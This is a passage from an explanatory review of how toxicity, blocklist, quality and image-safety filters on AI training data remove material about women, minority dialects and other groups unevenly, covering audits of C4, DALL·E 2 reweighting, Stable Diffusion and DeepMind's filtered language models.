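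Even this reading does not fit perfectly. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, their rates for any group would add up to 100% or more, but for men they add up to 77%. The higher rates for transgender people agree with what Dodge and colleagues found for words about sexual orientation, so the direction of the difference is plausible, but the sizes are not safe to use.

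In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while FastText flagged 8.1%. They treat this as the largest disparity in the audit but do not explain it. A few pornographic websites that repeat a nationality in hundreds of near-identical sentences could have produced it, and so could an error in matching words to regions. The confidence intervals would not reveal either problem, because they are calculated as if every sentence were independent. A general prejudice in the systems is an unlikely cause of near-total flagging, especially as the same blocklist flagged 70.9% of sentences for the neighbouring Caribbean. The result is weak evidence of how filters treat Central Americans until someone reads the sentences.

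The researchers also had two undergraduate linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information, such as a description of how to examine a wart, which FastText had flagged. They also wanted to keep political opinions and first-person testimony.

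The 88.5% figure suggests many false positives, but it is not an estimate for all flagged text, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, which are presumably harder than average. The study also relied on only two annotators, who disagreed on 15% of the sentences. Some of their reasons conflicted. The most common reason for deleting a sentence was that it treated sex workers as commodities, but the reason given for keeping 22 sentences was that sex workers should remain visible.

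Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or harmful in how they represented people. Nobody has checked how many of those classifications were right.

### What quality filters remove

Quality filters remove far more text than any of these deletions. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) measured how much of a common pool of web text remains after some widely used filtering recipes. The recipe for RefinedWeb, a large open collection, left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, left 2.1%. When a developer keeps only one word in fifty, the classifier's criteria largely determine what text the model is trained on.

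In the study of names, the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, and a larger share of men's than of women's. The OpenWebText filter would raise women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 24.7%. Every word list and toxicity classifier caused a smaller shift, in the opposite direction. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not explain the increase, but they warn against attributing it to the removal of harmful text, because the quality filters mostly kept such text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged (the paper's prose gives 93.5%). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences were therefore about a quarter more common after the OpenWebText filter than before it, so a developer who hopes a quality filter will also remove abuse may end up with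 a higher proportion of it.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose websites such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million sites with a page on which the owners describe themselves, extracted the owners' occupations and locations, and took one other page from each site. They then ran ten filters for quality or for English. With most of these, they simulated deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a group that the filter treated like everyone else would lose 10% of its pages.

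A filter modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Another, trained to prefer Wikipedia, removed 22% of pages from cleaning and similar services and 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Filters that preferred pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, and one of them favoured software engineers and game designers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five quality filters that used a trained model, though the relationship was weak. These filters were probably reacting to subject matter, since an encyclopedia contains a lot about composers and little about house inspections.

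The researchers expected filters to favour the edited prose of organisations over the colloquial writing of individuals, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. A set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many organisations' pages were short and repetitive, or came from online shops. The same rules removed 47% of pages in a cluster labelled "fashion, women" and 19% of those about law. Many of the fashion pages are lists of products, so this difference does not look like a bias against women's interests.

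Filters meant to keep only English text had a geographical bias. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages did mix languages or repeat their text in translation. Others were in English but full of local names, which the filters misclassified as another language. The filters still gave Asian pages low scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length, and a country's wealth did not predict its scores.

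The study leaves out race and gender, because people seldom state them on such pages and guessing would be unreliable. It also tests each filter alone, whereas developers run several in a row. All 10.3 million sites had already passed one English-language filter, so the losses among people who write mixed or non-standard English are probably larger than these figures indicate.

### What developers no longer disclose

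Nobody outside the companies can run these audits on the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data, from word lists to human review. For ten models from 2023 and 2024, including Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no description of any such method. Other reports are too vague for anyone to repeat the filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality content but doesn't describe them in enough detail. Outsiders may be unable to inspect even a named filter. Arnett and colleagues point out that DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google SafeSearch, a proprietary product aimed mainly at pornography.

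Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a period around 2021 when developers published their filters and sometimes the unfiltered data. This became less common as companies turned to safety measures applied after pre-training. Broader disclosure has also declined. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The 2025 edition added new criteria and companies, so some of the fall may be due to a harder test. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14 and share no information about their training data.

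Developers who don't describe their filters may still use crude ones. Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists for web text in 2021, but *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-language model, describes using rules and word lists to remove profane content.

The developers of Dolma, an open collection, published their filters and tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides lists of the web addresses in three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX, and counts of websites in 96 editions of Common Crawl. Outsiders can compare these to see which sites a collection dropped, without having to download the text. The lists don't show which filter dropped a page, and outsiders can't make this comparison for a collection whose developer publishes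 nothing.

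## Image generators that drew fewer women after filtering

Most audits of text collections count what a filter deleted without training a model on what is left. In 2022, OpenAI tested the effect of filtering images by training the same image generator with and without a filter. For some prompts, the version trained on filtered data drew more men and fewer women. The filter was meant to remove violent and sexual pictures, not stereotypes.

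### The DALL·E 2 filter

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, then draws a new picture to fit a *prompt*, the user's written request. DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), a post by OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol, describes how the company first removed graphic violence and sexual content from this data.

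The engineers defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier on them. To reduce false positives, they then set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label what it flagged. To find what it was missing, they searched the collection for pictures similar to the forbidden ones the classifier tended to pass, and had people label those too.

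For the final run, OpenAI set the classifiers' threshold to miss as few unwanted images as possible, and accepted many false positives. It reasoned that further training can always teach a model something new, but making it forget something is much harder. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To check the filter, the engineers trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic material when prompted for it, as intended. But when the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. Because the settings were the same, the filter is the likely cause.

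The engineers then looked for the same effect in the data. Counting women in hundreds of millions of pictures is hard, so they counted words in the captions. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often.

That gap alone is too small to explain the CEO pictures. Suppose women made up 30% of the CEOs in the unfiltered data, and the filter removed images of women and men at these average rates. Women's share would fall only to 0.30 × 0.86 / (0.30 × 0.86 + 0.70 × 0.94), or about 28%. Perhaps the filter removed women from office scenes at a much higher rate than elsewhere. Developers also tend to run image generators at settings that favour typical pictures over variety, which can turn a majority in the data into nearly all of the output. The example may also be an extreme one, but OpenAI published no count of the men and women in either copy's pictures that would settle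 this.

### Why the filter removed more women

OpenAI suggested two possible causes. Even if the dataset contained about as many women as men, it may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often. The classifiers may also have been biased, because of how the engineers built them or how they defined the categories.

Web data seems to sexualise women. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. Queries such as "Latina", "Desi" and "nun" repeatedly returned sexual pictures, although the collection's makers had put the share of such pictures below 1%. In *Large image datasets* (2020), researchers ran a detector of sexual images over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and found that young women dominated the highest-scoring categories. However, a biased detector would also produce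 this second result.

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of the three detectors tested on paintings wrongly flagged works depicting women significantly more often than works depicting men. Researchers who used such a detector in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) also warned that detectors tend to flag more images of women than of men as sexually suggestive. But none of these detectors was OpenAI's.

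The two causes are also hard to separate. A classifier could give a man and a woman the same score whenever their pose and clothing match, and still delete more acceptable pictures of women than of men. This would happen if more of the acceptable pictures of women showed bare skin and the engineers had set the threshold to catch every unacceptable picture. Telling the causes apart would require comparing matched pictures of men and women, and OpenAI reported no such test.

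Captions on pornography seldom mention chief executives, so deleting pornography should barely change who appears in pictures of CEOs. The CEO example therefore suggests that either the filter also deleted ordinary pictures of professional women, or the model applies the overall balance of men and women in its data to prompts that do not mention gender. Better classifiers could reduce the false positives in the first case, but the second effect would remain even if the classifiers made no mistakes.

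### How OpenAI reweighted the data

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training, a method called *reweighting*. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, which leaves one dog for every two cats. A model trained on the result will probably draw too many cats. Multiplying the loss on every dog picture by 2 can correct this, because mistakes on dogs then change the model twice as much, as if each dog picture appeared twice.

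This is easy when somebody knows that dogs are the problem. In a real dataset nobody can list every kind of picture that a filter has thinned out, so the engineers trained another classifier to find them. They showed it equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had it guess which dataset each picture came from. If a kind of picture is commoner in the unfiltered dataset, the classifier will lean towards "unfiltered" when it sees one. Each surviving picture then gets the weight

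weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

where P(unfiltered | image) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture came from the unfiltered dataset. An estimate of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Applied to the cats and dogs, with a classifier that can recognise the species and nothing else, the formula works out as follows.

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfiltered dataset | 1/2 | 1/2 |
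| Share of the filtered dataset | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Estimated probability of "unfiltered" | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Share of the filtered dataset × weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat, and the original balance returns.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's rule and identify every deleted picture, but those pictures no longer need weights. It would not distinguish among the remaining pictures, because all of them are in both datasets. With 5% of the data deleted, each remaining picture would get the same weight of 0.95, and the balance among them would not change. The engineers wanted a classifier that could detect broad categories but not predict which individual pictures the filter would delete. They therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, an OpenAI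 model that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers so that a program can compare them.

They then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the biased examples found earlier, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model. When they recounted the caption words, counting each caption in proportion to its picture's weight, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down. The post gives its before and after figures in inconsistent order, so it is unclear which word ended up slightly more frequent. The correction helped with most of the words they checked, but not all. The weights came from the pictures alone, so an improvement in the captions is a reasonable check on them, but it only tests the data. OpenAI did not publish a count of the women that the repaired model drew.

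Reweighting also leaves the original bias in place. OpenAI aimed to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew mostly male CEOs. Later in 2022, OpenAI added a separate technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving a race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

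A weight also cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter deleted completely, because there are no examples left to weight. If the filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, for example, the repaired model would learn as little about breastfeeding as the filtered one. If five such photographs survived, a large weight would make the model train on the same five over and over. The same post describes how OpenAI's models sometimes copied training pictures that had many near-duplicates in the data, so very large weights may encourage copying as well.

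Reweighting may undo some of the filtering because it gives the largest weights to the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones. These include ordinary pictures of women, but presumably also sexual and violent pictures that scored just below the filter's threshold. OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model produced more of that material.

### Loosening the filter in later models

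For its next image generator, OpenAI changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to the company, this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were overrepresented in the sexual imagery that the filters removed. OpenAI repeated both of its earlier explanations for that overrepresentation, and published no figures on how much the change helped.

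OpenAI's later findings about DALL·E 3 conflict. According to the 2023 card, it tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and young. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 86% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew were male, as were 61% of the people in its group pictures. The figures for the newer generator built into GPT-4o were 79% and 56%.

The results most likely conflict because the prompts differed. The 2025 test used prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", which don't specify gender. The 2023 description was based on pictures that early users had requested, and those users may often have asked for women. Neither measurement compares two copies of one model, as the GLIDE experiment did, so neither shows the effect of the narrower filters.

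OpenAI's public documents have since focused on other measures. The safety measures in the 2025 addendum are refusing requests, blocking prompts, blocking finished pictures and protecting minors, and OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining bias mainly by adding more diverse examples after pre-training. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers classifiers that check prompts and pictures, but does not mention filters for training data or the gender of the people the model draws.

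Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, had a similar problem with a stricter filter. It removed adult content from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic ones. A model that could draw both could presumably combine them, which is a strong reason to filter.

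Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter for sexual content had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, interiors and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company did not break the loss down by gender, so this case doesn't show whether the filter removed more women than men.

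Stability AI responded by restoring some of the data. The detector gives each picture a probability of being unsafe, and version 2.0 used a cut-off of 0.1, which deleted even pictures that were probably harmless by that measure. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, version 2.1 started from the 2.0 model and received 55,000 more training steps at that cut-off, then 155,000 at a cut-off of 0.98. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and fewer false positives in the filter. This fits OpenAI's argument that a developer can filter hard at first and teach the model the missing material later. Restoring data can also bring back kinds of pictures that reweighting can't. However, a cut-off of 0.98 keeps every picture with a lower score, and the company published no measurement of how much sexual material returned along with the pictures of people.

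### A filter that matched pictures to captions

A filter can reduce the share of women without looking for sexual content. Many captions on the web describe their pictures badly, so developers use CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture and delete the low-scoring pairs. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this kind of filter on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind the public benchmark DataComp. They kept the best-matching 30%, as DataComp's makers had done. LAION used a similar filter to build the collections on which Stable Diffusion was trained.

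To estimate gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis program on 100,000 of the pictures and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method, which compared the faces with a database of people who had stated their own gender, gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with 25% of the female faces and 28% of the male ones passing the filter. Both methods sort people into two genders by appearance, and face-analysis programs make more mistakes on some groups than on others.

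Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for this pattern, in which the filter removes already scarce groups at the highest rates. Among the youngest faces, female ones were more common and passed the filter more often, but the reverse was true from about age 20 upwards. The pattern did not hold in the same way for race. White faces made up two-thirds of the faces in the raw sample, but faces that the second method classed as Black passed the filter most often and those it classed as Asian least often.

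Such a filter can strengthen stereotypes. Captions containing words such as "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned a man than when they mentioned a woman. The reverse was true for "queen" and "valentines". CLIP learned from web data which words usually go with which pictures, so it probably gives a lower score to a correct caption when the picture is unusual. A filter meant to remove bad captions would then also remove some of the counterexamples a model needs to unlearn a stereotype.

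The audit also casts some doubt on OpenAI's method of counting caption words. Captions that mentioned "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, about twice the rate for all pairs. Counting only captions would suggest that women had become more common in the dataset, although the share of female faces had fallen. Many of those captions may describe women's clothes or shoes rather than a woman. OpenAI used a different filter, and the CEO pictures are consistent with its word counts, but the true loss of pictures of women could be larger or smaller than 14%.

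Hong and colleagues did not train an image generator, so they could not show that this loss affects the images a model generates. They also audited data that had already been filtered for sexual content, and still found many images from sexually explicit websites.

### Whether mismatched captions could explain the result

Researchers often report that image generators exaggerate the biases in their data, and some of that exaggeration comes from the way they measure it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the people that Stable Diffusion draws for 62 occupations with those in its training pictures. For each occupation they calculated

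amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women and the model draws 10%, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average amplification was 12.57 points, but the comparison was uneven because the prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did. People mention gender most when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics, for example, but only 30% of male ones. The model therefore learns about female mechanics largely from captions that call them women, and learns what "mechanic" alone looks like from pictures with a higher share of men. Most of the amplification disappeared as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike.

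| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 |
| Same captions as in the first row, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

This objection does not remove the difference OpenAI found. Seshadri and colleagues compared a model with its training data, while OpenAI compared two models on the same prompt. Any mismatch between "a ceo" and the wording of captions affected both copies of GLIDE, so it cannot by itself explain why one drew women and the other drew hardly any. If anything, Seshadri and colleagues' finding makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because a model that reproduces its training data this closely should also reproduce a filter's changes to that data.

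The objection weakens the link between the CEO pictures and the word counts. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with captions that stated a gender, it drew that gender 98% of the time. For a prompt such as "a ceo", a model has to rely more on what it learned from captions that mention a CEO without stating the person's gender. OpenAI's counts of "woman" and "man" leave out those captions, so the filter may have removed far more or far less than 14% of the women in the images they describe.

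A single prompt also can't reliably show the size of an effect. Stable Diffusion drew women in 9.4% of its pictures for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and in 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work". The gap between OpenAI's two models could vary just as much between prompts, so measuring it would require counting the people in pictures from many prompts.

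## Weaker modelling of minority dialects and topics

OpenAI compared the images its two generators produced. With language models, researchers can measure how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered data predict the same text. A DeepMind team did this in 2021 with a filter for toxicity rather than stereotypes. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text by or about every group tested, and the decline was largest for minority groups.

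### The loss gap

Researchers estimate a filter's *coverage loss*, the drop in a model's coverage of a group, with the *loss gap*:

loss gap = filtered model's loss − standard model's loss on the same text

The standard model is a copy trained without the filter. A gap of zero means the filter did not change how well the model predicts that text. A gap of 0.1 means perplexity rose by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10.5%. If the gap is larger for one group's text than for another's, the filter has reduced coverage of the first group more.

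Raw loss can't show how much a filter weakens a model's handling of a dialect or topic, because some text is harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the filter. In the DeepMind experiment, Welbl and colleagues measured the standard model's loss at 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Raw loss can also hide a problem. The standard model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on sentences about European Americans (3.68), so an engineer who ranked groups by raw loss would have worried least about Hispanic Americans, the ethnic group that the filter harmed most.

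The gap also leaves out any damage that predates the toxicity filter. Both models were trained on C4, whose blocklist had already removed AAE documents at a much higher rate than WAE ones. Welbl and colleagues think the scarcity of AAE in C4 probably explains the standard model's high loss on AAE tweets.

### DeepMind's filtered models

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on C4. They then trained three more copies on versions of C4 that they had filtered with Perspective API at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. These thresholds are severe compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for content moderation.

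To test whether the filter reduced toxic output, they had each model write 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts taken from web text, and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. The table gives these results along with the loss on three kinds of text. The last column is for a smaller model trained on all of C4.

| | Standard | Filtered at 0.2 | Filtered at 0.1 | Filtered at 0.05 | Small standard (417 million parameters) |
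|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 documents kept | 100% | 85% | 57% | 22% | 100% |
| Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | 87% | 63% | 56% | 41% | – |
| Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | 44% | 28% | 20% | 17% | – |
| Loss on C4 text scoring below 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| Loss on C4 text scoring 0.5 or more | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 2.91 |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

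The filter worked as its designers intended. Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic, with almost no change in how grammatical or comprehensible it was, even in samples from the most strictly filtered model.

When Perspective API scored a continuation above 0.75 for toxicity, the raters were much less likely to agree that it was toxic if it came from a filtered model. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. Stricter filtering to lower the automatic score further might therefore remove more harmless text about gay people without making the output much less toxic.

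To compare topics, the researchers used Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The standard model predicted the sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for women than for men. It also rose more for the minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and most for Hispanic Americans. The researchers plotted these gaps but did not give their values, so the order of the groups is clearer than the size of the differences.

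Encyclopedia sentences about actors are seldom rude, so removing insults from the training data doesn't fully explain the model's weaker performance on them. The most likely explanation is that Perspective API gave higher scores to harmless documents that mentioned these groups, and the filter deleted them. At such low thresholds, a slightly higher score is enough to get a document deleted.

The standard model already predicted WAE tweets better than AAE tweets, and the loss gap was also larger for AAE tweets. Perspective API scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. If it scored web documents similarly, the filter would have deleted those in AAE at a higher rate than those in WAE.

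The filter made the model worse at predicting AAE, but it would also give people writing in AAE fewer toxic replies. Human raters scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard model averaged 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for WAE, while the model with the strictest filter averaged 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 samples per setting, the differences between the dialects are within the margin of error, but the fall for AAE is fairly clear.

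### How far the smaller dataset explains the result

The strictest filter deleted 78% of the documents, and a model trained on less text may get worse at everything. On C4 as a whole, the model trained with this filter had about the same loss as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

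Training another copy of the model on a random 22% of C4 and measuring its loss on each group's text would settle this directly. Welbl and colleagues did not report such a control, but their other results suggest that the smaller amount of training data was not the main cause.

All the models trained for 300,000 steps, with 256 sequences of text per step. That makes 76.8 million sequences, close to the 78 million documents in the smallest collection. Even if each sequence was several times as long as a typical document, the model with the strictest filtering was trained on its documents only a few times. Repetition becomes less useful after about four passes, according to earlier work that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites, and Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that their models were memorising the smaller collections at the expense of new text.

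The middle threshold gives better evidence. It removed 43% of the documents, yet loss rose by only 0.02 on text scoring below 0.1, the kind the filter kept, while loss on text likely to be toxic rose by 0.66. The strictest filter raised loss on the low-scoring text by 0.17, but it had also deleted about three-fifths of the documents in that range, since 57% of C4 scored no more than 0.1 and only 22% no more than 0.05.

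The small standard model was generally weaker than the large one, with a loss 0.25 higher on low-scoring text and 0.29 higher on text likely to be toxic. The strictest filtered model's loss exceeded the large standard model's by 0.17 and 0.90 respectively. The difference in loss between clean and toxic text therefore depended more on which text the filter deleted than on how much it deleted.

The differences between groups are harder to be sure about. Even random deletion could harm a rare dialect more than a common one, because a fifth of the AAE on the web may be too little text to learn from, while a fifth of the standard English is still an enormous amount. This could explain part of the dialect result, but it is less convincing for the actors, since the standard model had predicted sentences about women and men equally well.

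Later experiments also suggest that a smaller collection need not make a model worse, at least on average:

- *Dolma* (2024), which documents the open collection of that name, compared two thresholds for its filters for toxic and sexual content. The stricter one removed 29% to 35% of the text and the looser one 5.5% to 7.3%. Models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on standard benchmarks after the stricter filtering.
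- *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality German collection worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered one.
- *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that the advantage eventually reverses. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better after learning from a raw web sample than from any of five versions filtered for language or quality. For the whole 240-trillion-token web archive that the researchers sampled, they put the crossing point at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs.

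None of these comparisons shows how the filters affected different groups. A developer who looks only at average performance may find that a strict filter improves the model, and so have no reason to check whether the model has become worse at AAE.

### What the loss gap can miss

A large gap is good evidence of a coverage loss, but a small gap is weak evidence that there isn't one. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a related method, in which a program checks a model's finished text and rejects what it classifies as toxic. Suppose the program accepts each text with a probability of at least ε, however biased it is. The probability of producing any given document can then fall by no more than a factor of ε. Because loss is an average over the document's n tokens,

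increase in loss ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If the program accepts only one in 100 million texts about female actors, −ln(ε) is 18.4. This penalty applies once per document, so averaged over a document of 1,000 tokens, it raises the loss by at most 0.018 per token. A system that almost never writes about female actors could therefore have almost the same loss on text about them as one that often does.

The proof doesn't cover filtered training data directly. But a model that learned its filtered data perfectly would behave like an unfiltered model with such a program attached, so it could have the same hidden bias. Real models learn imperfectly, which may explain the gaps that Welbl and colleagues found. Finding out whether a model avoids a group requires other tests, such as counting how often it mentions the group unprompted or asking people to judge what it writes.

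### Steering a finished model away from toxic text

Xu and colleagues used human judgements as well as perplexity, but they did not delete any pre-training data. They applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2 medium, which had already been trained. One was further training on comments labelled non-toxic, which is the closest of the four to deletion. Two others steered the model as it generated text. PPLM adjusted the model's internal state using a toxicity classifier, and GeDi combined its predictions with those of a second model. The last generated ten continuations and returned the one a classifier scored as least toxic.

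The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Some were in WAE, some were AAE versions of the same tweets, and others mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the WAE tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets mentioning minorities. A loss gap is the logarithm of a ratio of perplexities, so these increases correspond to gaps of about 0.74 and 1.46. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on AAE, and stronger steering made the disparity worse. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

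Crowdworkers compared continuations from the altered models with those from ordinary GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the altered models less toxic, but rated continuations of AAE prompts lower than those of WAE prompts for staying on topic, fluency and style. For staying on topic, they preferred GeDi's continuations over GPT-2's half as often when the prompt was in AAE as when it was in WAE. GeDi continued one AAE prompt, about a man disrespecting a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

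Xu and colleagues attribute the disparities to annotation bias and sampling bias in the labelled comments. A filter's classifier can have the same biases, so these results make the explanation for DeepMind's findings more plausible. But steering can push a model much further from its normal behaviour than deletion does, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the size of filtering's effects.

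Part of the disparity may also come from differences between the training and test data. The methods relied on online comments, while the test used tweets, and tweets in AAE may resemble those comments less than tweets in WAE do. Further training on any large set of comments could then make a model worse at modelling AAE, even if every label were correct. Training a copy of the model on unselected comments would show how much of the disparity arises this way. Görge and colleagues used this kind of control in their work on stereotypes.

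### Evidence from larger and newer models

DeepMind trained copies of a model with and without a toxicity filter and reported the loss for each group. No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on a larger model. The recent audits by Deas and colleagues, Stranisci and Hardmeier, and Stranisci and colleagues examine what filters remove, but don't train models on the filtered data. The newer evidence comes from comparisons in which more than the filter varies, or from tests of finished models.

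*Paloma* (2023) compared six models of about a billion parameters, each trained on roughly 150 billion tokens from a different collection, so the amount of training cannot explain differences between them. Although longer training should make a model better at predicting almost any text, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 of the test's several hundred subject areas and communities between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, and the one trained on mC4-en got worse on 43. The other four models had six such cases in total. mC4-en is a larger English collection made by the same methods as C4, including the blocklist. For one of the declines, the researchers suggest that the blocklist had removed words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. RefinedWeb, which blocks adult material by web address instead of by word, did not have this problem.

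This is consistent with the idea that a blocklist can weaken a model's performance on a topic, but the collections also differed in their sources and other cleaning rules. The C4 model's most extreme failure was on scientific papers full of typesetting code and was unrelated to social groups.

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test using *SLAyiNG*, a collection of 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang. They tested billion-parameter models trained on 25 different data mixtures, and measured loss per byte of text to compare models with different vocabularies fairly. With every mixture, the models predicted slang associated with African American and Latine communities less well than slang with no specified ethnicity.

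Veloso and colleagues also scored each model on WinoQueer, a test of bias against LGBTQ people. Models with less bias tended to be worse at predicting queer slang (rank correlation −0.34). The researchers suggest that a collection with more queer slang also contains more hostile or ill-informed text about queer people, so a model learns both or neither. The evidence is weak, because with only 25 mixtures the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.07, and there may be no relationship.

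The researchers also tested which of Dolma's filters could explain where a model trained on it performed poorly. The model was worse at predicting slang terms in sentences that the quality filter scored low, but toxicity scores had no significant relationship with loss. Quality filters may therefore harm coverage of queer slang more than toxicity filters do. But informal sentences may be both harder to predict and less like the text that quality filters score highly. The toxicity result also doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding, since Dolma's makers chose the looser of their two toxicity thresholds, and their classifier scored only 7.8% of the SLAyiNG sentences above 0.5.

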